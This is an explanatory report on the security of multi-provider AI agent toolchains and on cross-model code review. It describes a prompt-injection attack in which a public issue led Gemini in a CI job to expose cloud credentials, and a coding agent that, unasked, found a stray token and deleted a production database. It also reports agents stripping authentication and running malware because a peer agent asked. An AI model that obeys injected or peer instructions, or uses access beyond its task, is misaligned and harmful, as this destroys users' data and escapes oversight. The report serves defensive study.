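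No major provider is known to sign its tool calls. In April, Liu and colleagues found none that did. Crosley, relying on their work, wrote in October that providers had yet to offer signing, and in November Wu and colleagues discussed it only as a research proposal. A mixed toolchain would need all its providers to adopt signing, preferably in a common format. If only three of four signed their replies, the gateway could still change the commands of the fourth provider's agent.

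A signature also cannot stop a gateway from copying secrets in a request, because the gateway reads the request before the provider receives it. Sign-c can optionally encrypt the content, leaving only routing information readable. A signature does not show that a command is safe, either. In PromptPwnd, Gemini itself produced the harmful commands after reading a stranger's issue, and Google's signature on them would have been valid.

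## Agents with cloud credentials: a project takeover and an accidental deletion

A team can usually undo a bad code change by restoring an earlier version. Mistakes in a cloud account are harder to reverse, because an agent with the right credentials can delete a database and its backups together. In the earlier example, only D's agent was supposed to have such credentials. Two cases from 2026 show how agents doing other work can get them too. In one, security researchers used a bug report to take over a Google cloud project. In the other, a coding agent deleted a company's production database by accident.

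### How workload identity works

A build job that uses a cloud service has to prove its identity. The simplest way is to store a permanent key in the repository's settings, but a thief can use a stolen key until someone replaces it. Workload identity avoids this by giving each job temporary access. Google's *Use Gemini CLI Security Extension for GitHub PR reviews* describes how this works with run-gemini-cli, Google's official action for running Gemini CLI in GitHub Actions:

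1. GitHub gives the job a signed token that names its repository and workflow.
2. The job sends the token to Google Cloud, which checks it against rules that the customer has set.
3. If the token passes, Google Cloud returns a temporary access token.
4. The job uses the access token to act as a service account, an identity for a program instead of a person. The roles of that account determine what the job can do.

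Google recommends workload identity over a Gemini key, which may carry broad permissions, leak into logs and take time to replace. It says workload identity "tightens auth significantly".

### From a public issue to a cloud project

Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access*, published on 18 August 2026, describes an attack on a Google job that ran Gemini to sort new issues in the Gemini CLI repository. Pillar's researchers put hidden instructions in a public issue, which led Gemini to run commands inside the job. The job used workload identity and kept its temporary cloud credentials in an unencrypted file, so the researchers could use them to act as the job's service account. That account could act as other service accounts, which gave the researchers Editor rights over the Google Cloud project, enough to create, change and delete most of its resources.

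A list of permitted tools should have stopped the attack at the start. *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026), an earlier Pillar report on the same kind of job, explains why such a list failed. Google ran Gemini CLI in a mode that approves every tool call, and in that mode the client ignored the detailed limits on commands. Even if a project permitted only a command that prints text, Gemini could still run any other command. The August report also cites a broken allowlist as a cause, and the same flaw probably broke it.

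Gemini's refusals gave little protection either. According to Lisichkin, the model refused five researchers who asked for secrets by name, but followed Pillar's instructions, which never mentioned secrets.

Google responded to the earlier report quickly:

- **16 April:** Pillar reported the flaw, and Google acknowledged it and deleted the issues that had exposed credentials.
- **17 April:** Google disabled the vulnerable job in several repositories. Pillar had found the same job in at least eight Google repositories besides Gemini CLI's.
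- **24 April:** Google released Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and run-gemini-cli 0.1.22, which enforce the list of permitted tools even when the client approves calls automatically.

Google also published an advisory, which covers Meged's separate finding as well. It has a CVE number, according to Corgea's *Gemini CLI*, so customers could track this flaw more easily than the ones that vendors fixed without an announcement.

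The excessive cloud permission was a separate problem, and it came from the setup that Google offered to everyone who used run-gemini-cli. Google told Pillar that its own project was a dedicated sandbox used only for sorting Gemini CLI's issues, which limited the harm to Google. But a customer who followed the same instructions in a project that also held databases or production servers could have exposed those too.

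Google had fixed the setup code by August, but correcting a setup script does not remove roles that earlier versions granted. Administrators who used an earlier version should check their service accounts.

This was an inherited failure, and mixing providers did not contribute to it. Google supplied the model, the client, the action, the setup instructions and the cloud project, and GitHub supplied only the pipeline.

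### Why temporary credentials did not prevent the takeover

An expiry time limits how long a thief can use a credential, but not what the thief can do with it. An older version of Google's setup script, reproduced in Google's *GitHub PR incelemeleri için Gemini CLI Security Extension'ı kullanma*, gives a maximum token lifetime of 10 minutes. An automated attack can finish well within that time. The hijacked agent also runs inside the job, while the credentials are valid.

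An attacker may be able to extend that time. In the attack Lisichkin described in May, a stolen GitHub token worked only while the job was running, but the hidden instructions could keep the job open for another five minutes.

A temporary credential can also lead to a stronger one. Lisichkin warns that "the token the attacker steals is rarely the one they use". In April, Pillar used the token from the issue-sorting job to start a second job that could change the repository's code. Pillar demonstrated this in its own copy of the workflows, with a weakened prompt, so the evidence is less direct than in its August report. In August, the job's service account gave access to more powerful accounts. An attacker with Editor rights could then create a server that kept running after every stolen token had expired.

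Narrower permissions would have broken this chain. Google Cloud's *Create short-lived credentials for a service account* shows how to let one service account obtain credentials for a single named account. An issue-sorting job needs to use Gemini but has no obvious need to act as an account that can edit the whole project.

Expiry is more useful against credentials that people have forgotten about, such as the one in the PocketOS case.

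### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database. The agent used Cursor as its client and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as its model, and the database was hosted by Railway, a cloud company. PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives the following account:

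1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the production system, when it found that some credentials did not match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for a Railway token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes.
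4. The agent sent one deletion request. Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation.

The deletion took nine seconds. It also destroyed the volume's backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The most recent other backup PocketOS could restore was three months old.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage. But in Crane's post, 30 hours is how long Railway had been unable to say whether it could recover the data, and by then PocketOS was running again on the old backup.

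Railway recovered the data, and Crane announced this on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Particle News reports that the data came from Railway's off-site disaster backups.

Abdelwahab confirms on Railway's blog that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Crane is the only source for the details of the task and the agent's instructions.

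### Who was responsible

Each company controlled a different part of the system, and each part had a weakness.

| Company | What it supplied | What went wrong | Public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model | The model requested a deletion that nobody wanted | No known statement |
| Cursor | The client and its standing instructions | The client let the request through | No known statement |
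| Railway | Hosting, tokens and volume backups | One broad token could delete the data and its backups at once | The API treated the request like any other authenticated one; Railway later changed how deletion works |
| PocketOS | The task, the project's rules and the stored token | The agent could read the token, and the newest separate backup was old | Cursor and Railway were at fault |

Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor because Railway's weaknesses affected all its customers. He left the model's share of responsibility for a later post. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, at first replied that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Abdelwahab later said that Railway's API had handled the request as it would one from a build pipeline. The two statements are compatible if Cooper meant that Railway should have prevented the deletion and Abdelwahab was describing how the API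 worked at the time.

The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, also criticised PocketOS for keeping a powerful token where the agent could find it. Crane had already said that PocketOS would never have stored the token if Railway had made clear what it could do. Both points are reasonable. A customer should know what its credentials can do, but a token created to manage web domains should not be able to delete a database.

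Crane asked the agent to explain itself and published the reply as a "confession". The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This is weak evidence of why it acted, since a model can write a plausible explanation from the conversation record afterwards. The reply is more useful for the rule it quotes, which prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule did not literally cover it. Even a broader rule would have been only an instruction that the model might not follow. Crane concludes that the tokens and the API have to enforce such limits.

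Only one agent was involved in the deletion, so it was an inherited failure, and PocketOS's setup was not strictly a mixed toolchain. But having several suppliers made it harder for any one of them to recognise the danger. Railway received a valid request with no indication that the user had asked only for work on staging. Cursor had the task but did not control which operations Railway's token allowed. The Google case shows that a single supplier can also leave such a gap, so buying everything from one company might not have prevented the deletion.

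### Scope, reversibility and the chance to stop

Both credentials allowed far more than their purpose required. Google's job was meant to sort issues, but its credential led to control of a project. PocketOS's token was for web domains, but it could also delete production data. An expiry time might have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, where the token was left over from earlier work, but it did not stop Pillar, whose credentials were fresh.

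Neither case is known to have caused permanent loss, but for different reasons. Pillar was demonstrating a flaw in a project that Google had set aside for this work. PocketOS was lucky that Railway had another copy of the deleted data, and neither company seems to have been sure of this during the first 30 hours.

No person had a chance to stop either action. Google's client approved commands automatically, and Railway deleted the data as soon as it received the request. PocketOS contacted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes, but the data was already gone.

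In a mixed toolchain, every agent that can read a file can use the credentials in it. If provider A's coding assistant finds the token meant for provider D's deployment agent, it can act on the cloud account without going through the reviewer or the scanner. Adding agents to the same workspace means more of them could use the token, though nobody has measured how much this raises the risk.

### Separate deployment identities

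A company can give each job its own service account, with only the roles the job needs. GitHub's signed token identifies the workflow, so Google Cloud can limit deployment access to the workflow that deploys. Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with deployment pipelines* requires an administrator role for setting up these rules. No agent should hold that role, because the agent could then change the rules.

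The method also works with other model providers. Anthropic's *Use WIF with Google Cloud* explains how a program on Google Cloud can exchange its Google identity for a short-lived Claude token, and OpenAI offers an equivalent. A company can therefore stop storing permanent keys for both. But if all its agents share one Google service account, an attacker who takes over one agent may be able to request tokens for every provider that trusts the account.

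Separate identities help only if agents cannot read one another's credentials. Google had withheld the GitHub token from Gemini in its issue-sorting job, but an earlier step had saved the same token to disk. Lisichkin recommends changing that step's default setting so that it doesn't save credentials. Deployment tokens should stay in the deployment system and off developers' computers, where a coding agent may search for them.

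### Plans that a person approves

An agent can prepare a change without being able to carry it out. It uses a read-only credential to write a plan that lists what the change would create, modify and delete. After a person approves the plan, a separate program with its own credential carries out exactly that plan. Terraform, a widely used tool for managing cloud resources, can save a plan and apply it later.

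Crane wants deletions to require a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name would be weak protection, because an agent that can call the API can usually supply the name too. A message to a person's phone is stronger, as long as the agent cannot read its messages.

The person approving an action also needs accurate information. If PocketOS's agent did mistake the volume for a staging volume, its summary would have repeated the mistake, and a developer might have approved the deletion. The facts in the approval request, such as which service uses the volume and whether that service is in production, should therefore come from the cloud provider.

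The client alone is not reliable for this check. Cursor advertises a planning mode that keeps agents read-only until the user approves, but Crane cites a Cursor employee who acknowledged a critical bug in that mode in December 2025. If the credential cannot delete anything, a bug in the client does less damage.

### Deletion delays

Before the incident, Railway kept volumes for 48 hours after someone deleted them through its website, but deletions through the API, which agents use, took effect immediately. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to the API and also began delaying the deletion of backups, according to daily.dev's summary of its post. Railway is also making it easier to limit what a token can do.

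A delay would probably have reduced the PocketOS incident to a short interruption, since Crane noticed the loss within minutes. It protects rarely used data less well. If an agent deletes an old archive on a Friday evening, the 48 hours end on Sunday evening, perhaps before anyone has noticed. The company should therefore alert a person whenever a deletion begins, and the agent's credential should not be able to shorten the delay.

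A delay on deleting volumes also does not protect the data inside them from changes. An agent that can log in to a database may erase or overwrite its records while the volume stays in place. The company needs an earlier copy of the records to undo that.

### Backups that no agent can reach

PocketOS recovered its recent data from a backup that its Railway token evidently could not delete. The volume backups protected against some errors, but a single request could delete them along with the original data. Railway documented this in a warning that Crane describes as buried.

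A company can keep backups of its data in a separate account and give none of its agents credentials for that account. The program that makes the backups needs permission to add new copies but not to delete or replace old ones. Ideally the account is with a second cloud provider, which can reduce the risk because a token from the first provider gives no access to the second's storage.

The copies also have to be recent. With a separate daily backup, PocketOS could have lost at most about a day of bookings instead of three months. Regular trial restores would show a company, before it loses data, how old its newest usable copy is and how long recovery takes.

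## Reviewing one model's code with another: what the experiments found

Code review should stop a bad change before it reaches production, where backups and deletion delays can only limit the damage. The main security argument for mixing providers is that a different model will catch what the first one missed. *The End of Code Review* (2026) recommends that several independent reviewers, potentially built on different models, all agree before a change goes ahead. How much this helps depends on how often the models miss the same flaws.

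### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Suppose that two models each miss 20% of the flaws in a project. If they miss flaws independently, both miss 4%, because 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%. The general formula is:

Share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of flaws that the first and second models miss, and their product is the share that both would miss by chance. The correlation between their misses, ρ (rho), is 0 if the misses are independent, positive if the models tend to miss the same flaws, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. The square root is the product of the two standard deviations, which measure how much each model's result varies from flaw to flaw. Multiplying it by ρ gives the share of flaws that both miss beyond chance.

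In the example, the square root is 0.16, so a correlation of 0.5 adds 0.08 to the original 0.04. Out of 1,000 flaws, one reviewer lets 200 through, two independent reviewers let 40 through, and two correlated reviewers let 120 through.

The second reviewer's own ability matters as much as the correlation. If the second model misses half of all flaws and the correlation is still 0.5, the formula gives 20% as the share of flaws that both models miss, which is the same share the first model misses alone. The second reviewer then catches nothing new, even if it comes from a different provider.

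Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the same reasoning to a writer and a reviewer, where p₁ is the chance that the writer introduces a flaw and p₂ is the chance that the reviewer misses it. These two failures are usually positively correlated because some code is hard for every model. Ghanem considers the use of different vendors weak evidence of independence, since vendors train their models on much of the same public code.

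The formula also describes accidental flaws better than deliberate ones, because an attacker can try a malicious change on both models and submit only a version that passes. Sometimes the attacker doesn't even need to test on both models. The Friendly Fire files deceived GPT-5.5 although the researchers had designed them for a Claude model.

### Software diversity as a reliability method

N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in the 1970s, used the same idea long before AI models wrote code. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a system runs all the programs and takes the majority answer. One team's mistake therefore does no harm unless other teams make it too.

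In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether programmers working separately make independent mistakes. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, then ran each version on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five agent clients, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed an initial screening. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, and changing provider does not make a specification clearer. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387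 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much majority voting among programs from different models improves reliability. They used twelve models and 224 programming problems. Combining five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. Groups of programs from a single model achieved less than 30% of their possible gain.

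A pair of programs that fails only when both programs fail is more like a writer and a reviewer. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) tested such pairs on three old programming-contest problems, using programs from 14 models and thousands that people had written years earlier. On one problem, for programs with an average failure rate of one in 100,000, pairing two AI programs made failure 119 times rarer, pairing two human programs made it 212 times rarer, and pairing a human program with an AI program made it 407 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, pairing would have made failure 100,000 times rarer.

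On another problem, programs from commercial models had high failure rates on 98 of the 99 test cases, possibly because they did not follow the exact output format. Human programmers found most of them only moderately difficult. Models from several companies can share a mistake that people rarely make, which is a reason to keep a human reviewer as well as a second model. The comparison is less clear for current teams, whose programmers often use AI themselves.

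### Models from different companies share errors

Multiple-choice tests had already shown that switching to another company's model makes only a modest difference. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed two public leaderboards in June 2025. On one, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On the other, which covered 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, against about 13%.

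After Kim and colleagues accounted for accuracy and other traits, two models from the same company agreed more often than other pairs, but only by about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. More accurate models, even those from different companies, also agreed on more of their errors. A company that combines the two best models available may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

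These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas ρ describes how often both are wrong. The percentages also come from exam questions, so they are only indirect evidence about code review.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026), Tieman and Markou tried to predict which models will fail together. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the responses in pairs, because two texts with a similar structure take up less space when compressed together. They then removed the effects of length and of which characters the responses contained.

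Models whose responses differed more by this measure were less likely to choose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The correlation was modest, averaging −0.22 after adjusting for ability and similarity of meaning. Tieman and Markou then used the measure to select groups of five models. Under majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. These results suggest that it may be better to choose a second model by measured differences than by vendor, but nobody has yet shown that the measure works for code review.

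### Claude and Codex reviewing each other

The most direct test of cross-provider review is a July 2026 experiment with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (run in Codex). *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested the models on 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest tasks. Each solution was a single Python file, which hidden tests checked.

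One model wrote a draft. The reviewer received the problem and the draft, looked for mistakes without running the code, and returned either the original program or a corrected version. The experiment tested each model alone and all four combinations of writer and reviewer.

| Writer | Reviewer | Tasks passed | Pass rate | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
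| Claude | None | 106 | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude | Codex | 96 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |
| Codex | None | 83 | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 |
| Codex | Codex | 98 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| Codex | Claude | 104 | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |

When Codex wrote the draft, most of the gain from review did not require a second provider. Codex added 15 passing tasks by reviewing its own drafts, and Claude added six more than that, a difference that could be due to chance.

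When Claude wrote the draft, review by Codex made the results worse. In one case, Codex replaced the sorted list in Claude's correct solution with a different data structure, and the new program failed the tests. Models also damaged their own work. Codex deleted a check that protected one of its programs from an unusual input, and Claude changed how one of its correct solutions handled a boundary case.

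In a sample of the changes, Xiang and colleagues noticed that helpful reviews tended to repair one small fault, while harmful ones often rewrote a correct program, but they did not count how often each happened. The count of fixes includes at least one unrelated to the program's logic, in which Claude removed formatting marks that had prevented the grader from reading Codex's code.

The design probably exaggerated the harm. Every reviewer had to return a complete program, with no separate step for deciding whether the draft needed changes. In a normal pipeline, a reviewer can post a comment instead of rewriting the code, and tests run again after each edit, so many of the broken programs would not have reached the main branch. The underlying tendency also appears in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), which found that models frequently judge correct code to be failing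 its requirements.

Claude may have gained nothing from review because it had already checked its work more. It took 86 seconds per task on its own, compared with 39 for Codex. Claude was also the stronger programmer on these tasks, so the benefit of review by a different model can't be separated from the benefit of review by a better one. Claude without review passed more tasks than Codex and Claude together, at about half the cost, so a team with access to both models would have done best to let Claude write the code and skip the review.

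This study measured whether programs gave correct answers, not whether they were secure. It also covered only one pair of models and no large projects, so it does not establish that Claude is generally the better reviewer.

### A fresh session, another call or a different model

Adding a second provider's reviewer usually changes three things at once: the reviewer starts a new conversation, the company pays for another review, and a different model does the work. In an October study, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tried to separate the effects of these changes.

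Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. The 150 errors included false facts, contradictions and missing functions. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models then reviewed the files in 900 sessions. Song scored individual reviews with F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its reported errors that matched planted ones. For pairs of reviews, Song counted the errors that at least one of the two reviews found.

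| Change tested | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | Claude in a new session, against Claude in the conversation that produced the file | F1 of 28.6% against 27.1%; not significant |
| Another call in the same conversation | Claude's second review, against its first | F1 of 21.7% against 27.1% |
| Another call in a fresh session | Two new Claude sessions, against one | 42.7% of errors found, against 37.3% |
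| Different model, same number of calls | One Claude and one GPT-5.4 session, against two Claude sessions | 56.7% of errors found, against 42.7%; significant |
| Mixed pair or GPT-5.4 twice | One Claude and one GPT-5.4 session, against two GPT-5.4 sessions | 56.6% of errors found, against 52.4%; not significant |

Starting a fresh conversation made little difference by itself, although Song's comparison also changed whether Claude could see the original request. Asking Claude to look again in the same conversation made the results worse, because the second review found fewer of the errors and raised more reports that matched none of them.

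Replacing one of two Claude sessions with GPT-5.4 had the largest effect. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than GPT-5.4 reviewing twice, so much of the benefit may have come from using a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside model, had F1 scores of 24.0% and 27.0% under two sets of instructions, no better than Claude reviewing its own work. This fits the arithmetic, by which a weak second reviewer may add little even if it differs from the first.

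Song also measured the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of errors both found by the number at least one found. In the mixed pair, Claude and GPT-5.4 found 85 errors between them, including 35 that both found, an overlap of 41%. Averaged over many pairs of sessions, two fresh Claude sessions overlapped by 52.2%. The overlap between Claude and another provider's model was lower, ranging from 36.5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 46.1% with GPT-5.4.

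Two sessions of one model thus disagree about many errors, and using another provider's model increases the disagreement somewhat. Low overlap is not an advantage in itself, however, since Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest overlap and also found the fewest errors.

In the mixed pair, Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, including 65 that Claude also missed. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 54 in common. The formula gives a correlation ρ of about 0.31, which is lower than in the opening example but clearly above zero.

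Several problems with the data limit these conclusions. One is that the pair that found 56.7% of the errors used Claude's best session, which found 56 errors, while Claude's other two sessions found 37 and 29. The mixed pairs' advantage did not depend entirely on that session, since every mixed pair found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and every pair of Claude sessions found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

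A program decided which reports matched the planted errors, partly by comparing keywords with descriptions in Korean. In the run behind the main comparison, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors Claude found. Song also excluded one set of Claude reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files, and could not check the remaining Claude records against raw output. When Song repeated the comparison on another researcher's public data, mixing models made no detectable difference.

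The average also includes tutorials, and the ranking was reversed on code. A fresh Claude session scored 40.7% on the ten code files, ahead of GPT-5.4's 37.2%, while the other providers' models did better on the tutorials. Ten files are too few to settle the matter, but the study's strongest evidence for using a second model came partly from material that was not code.

### Tests on security flaws

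The experiments by Ron, Nogueira, Almeida, Xiang and their colleagues measured wrong program output. Song measured planted general errors, and the studies by Kim and colleagues and by Tieman and Markou measured wrong answers to questions. A reviewer that is good at finding such mistakes may still miss a vulnerability, because insecure code often works correctly in normal use.

Models may share security blind spots. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs generated by nine models, which found that at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable. The models differed little and made broadly the same errors.

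*Does Teaming-Up LLMs Improve Secure Code Generation?* (Sabir, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several models could write more secure code together. It used four older models, including GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama, and added GPT-4o for some repairs. It also used CodeQL, a static analysis tool that searches code for known vulnerability patterns without running it. The table shows the share of final programs in which CodeQL found no vulnerability.

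| Arrangement | 112 difficult tasks | 106 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes | 48.2% | 78.8% |
| One model also checks and repairs the code | 61.4% | 77.4% |
| Models check one another's code | 70.5% | 79.3% |
| Models vote on whether code is secure | 57.1% | 79.3% |
| Models debate the code | 68.8% | 78.3% |
| Several models write, and CodeQL filters the results | 79.5% | 98.1% |
| The same, with several models repairing flaws | 95.5% | 94.3% |
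| CodeQL and repairs, plus models checking one another | 97.3% | 99.1% |

Having models check one another's code helped on the difficult tasks but barely on the others. Adding CodeQL produced much larger gains. Once CodeQL was added, further checks between models contributed only 1.8 and 4.7 percentage points.

The comparison favours CodeQL, however, because the same tool selected the programs and graded them. Code with a vulnerability that CodeQL cannot detect would count as secure in every row. The choice of tool also matters. When Sabir and colleagues replaced CodeQL with Bandit, a simpler scanner, it passed every Python program in the difficult set, including some that CodeQL flagged.

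*Broken by Default* (2026) used Z3, a program that checks logical statements, to prove that pieces of AI-written code were vulnerable. CodeQL detected none of the 90 proven cases. When asked to review the code, the models that had written it flagged 70 of 89 cases (78.7%), so they could recognise many of the flaws they had failed to avoid while writing.

Their miss rate of about 21% is close to the 20% in the opening example. Even a perfect reviewer from a second provider would have caught only 19 more cases. Because every program in the test was vulnerable, the results do not show how many false alarms the same reviewers would raise on safe code.

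In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) provide the best evidence from a real project. They searched an open-source AI gateway for undisclosed vulnerabilities, using 24 combinations of model and agent client. They ran each combination twice and confirmed 265 separate flaws in total.

The most successful combination, which used the model GLM-5.3, found 160 of the 265 flaws (60.4%) over its two runs. Only 38 flaws (14.3%) were found by just one combination, so most could be found by more than one model. The 105 flaws that the best combination missed were spread across the findings of 23 other combinations, so a company that added one more model would recover only some of them.

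Repeating a search with the same model also helped. An average run found 68% to 91% of the flaws that the same combination found in two runs, so a second run raised the total by roughly 10% to 47%. A fair test of adding a second provider therefore compares it with running the first model twice rather than once.

Each model also rechecked its own reports in a separate session. This removed many false reports, but it also discarded about one in ten of the findings that later review confirmed, counting both security flaws and ordinary bugs. Even after this filter, between 5.5% and 34.5% of security reports were false or unproven, depending on the combination. Checking a second model's reports can therefore take people a good deal of work.

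Song's study included a small security audit in which models from three providers examined two C libraries as an attacker, a defender and a system designer. The findings of different models in the same role overlapped by 15% on average, and those of one model in different roles overlapped by 23%. Changing the role in the instructions, which is easier than adding another model, produced almost as much variety as changing the model, but nobody confirmed that the findings were real.

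None of these studies included the experiment that would settle the security argument. In that experiment, one provider's model would write code containing vulnerabilities, and then another session of that model and a second provider's model would each get the same number of attempts to find them, using the same client and instructions.

### When a second provider earns its cost

Tests should come first. They check what the code does, whichever model wrote it, and can catch a reviewer's harmful rewrite. They are less effective at catching vulnerabilities, as the altered Django fixes passed the public tests.

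Static analysis is the next step for the kinds of flaws it covers. Ghanem points out that it works differently from a language model, so it does not share the model's learned blind spots. In Sabir and colleagues' experiment, each CodeQL check took 136 seconds on average, compared with one to three seconds for a model call, but had no model fees. CodeQL cannot replace review by a model, because it failed on the proven vulnerabilities.

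The easiest way to add that review is with a fresh session of the same model, which needs no new contract, key or agent client. This is especially worthwhile if nobody has yet asked the model to look for security flaws, since models can detect many flaws that they introduced.

A second provider is most likely to be worth paying for once these checks are in place and the company wants another independent review. The company would be paying for another session anyway, and Song's results support using a different model for it, provided that model is at least as good a reviewer as the first. If it is clearly weaker, another session of the first model is probably the better choice. The company should also consider having the second model write the code if that model is clearly better.

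Using a second model to review code can be inexpensive. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, GPT-5.6 Luna found an average of 105.5 security flaws per run at about $0.11 each, while Claude Opus 5 found 76.5 at $1.34 each. The bigger drawbacks are the time people spend on false reports and contradictory advice, and the extra access the new product receives. That access can add more risk than the reviews remove. A second reviewer also does not address flaws in the agent clients themselves.

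The reviewing model should have read-only access to the code and no deployment credentials. It should report a suspected flaw with evidence, such as an input that triggers it, instead of rewriting the program. The agent that wrote the code, or a person, can then make a small correction and the pipeline can rerun the tests. These restrictions are easiest to justify for code where a missed flaw could do serious damage, such as login systems, payment handling and deployment scripts.

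A company can also measure the benefit on its own code. Ghanem proposes comparing a reviewer's miss rate on the writing model's flaws with its miss rate on flaws from other sources. If the reviewer misses 30% of the writing model's flaws and 10% of the others, the ratio is 3, which suggests that the two models share blind spots. A ratio near 1 suggests independence. The company can run the same test on a fresh session of the writing model, and pay for the second provider only if its reviewer finds more flaws than the fresh session does in the same number of reviews, with a tolerable number of false reports.

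## Conflicting reviewers and misplaced trust between agents

A second reviewer helps only if the writing agent acts on the right findings. Contrast Security's *Too Many Cooks* describes a test in which extra review made a program less secure. The company, which sells application security software, had one agent write code and six others review it. The reviewers covered areas such as security, access control, code quality and whether the code did only what the specification asked for. The test went as follows:

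1. The writing agent built an administrative endpoint (an address that other programs can call) for deleting database records. It worked, but it did not check who was calling.
2. The reviewers reported the missing protection. The writing agent added checks that the caller had a valid login token and was an administrator.
3. Five of the six reviewers were then satisfied. The product reviewer reported the new authentication as a high-severity problem, because the specification had not asked for it.
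4. In its last round of edits, the writing agent removed the authentication, so anyone on the network could delete records.

The product reviewer had followed its instructions to flag anything beyond the specification. Its finding had the same severity label as the security findings, and the writing agent had no rule for choosing between them. Contrast Security argues that a flat list of findings like this favours deleting code. Resolving security findings usually means adding code, while resolving product findings usually means removing it, so deleting the disputed code is often the easiest way to settle an objection.

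Many review pipelines also keep no memory of earlier rounds. A reviewer who is satisfied with a security check reports nothing about it, so the next list of comments may include an objection to the check but not the reason for having it. The last step in this test was an edit, and the company describes no review after it. Another review might well have caught the problem, since the panel had found the same gap in the first version.

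The vendor observed this failure in one run, which shows that it can happen but not how often. The vendor does not say which models it used or whether they came from different providers. By Yang and colleagues' test, this was a combination failure, because the writing agent removed the authentication only after another agent objected to it. Mixing providers could make such conflicts harder to settle if each product grades severity on its own scale, but the vendor did not examine this.

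In a separate trial, four agents reviewed six specifications before anyone wrote code. Four specifications had deliberate design flaws, and the panel flagged all four. It also found problems in the two that were meant to be secure. One of these required a particular method for signing login tokens but did not require the program checking them to reject other methods, an omission known to allow forged tokens. Contrast Security agreed with the panel and concluded that it had mislabeled this specification as secure. The trial therefore had no sound specification on which to measure false alarms.

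### Requests from another agent

An agent may also follow a harmful request because another agent passed it on. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tested this with 18 models in July 2025 (*The Dark Side of LLMs*, 2025). They tried three ways of getting each model to install malware: a user's message, hidden text in a document, and a request from a second agent that had read such a document. They used six versions of the malicious prompt and ran each up to three times.

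| Source of the request | Models that ran the malware at least once | Prompts that worked on Claude Opus 4 | Prompts that worked on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Peer agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

A model counted as vulnerable if one attempt succeeded, so the 100% does not mean that models always obeyed their peers. The results for individual prompts are more informative and show that Claude Opus 4 was much more likely to run the malware for a peer than for a user, while GPT-4o was not.

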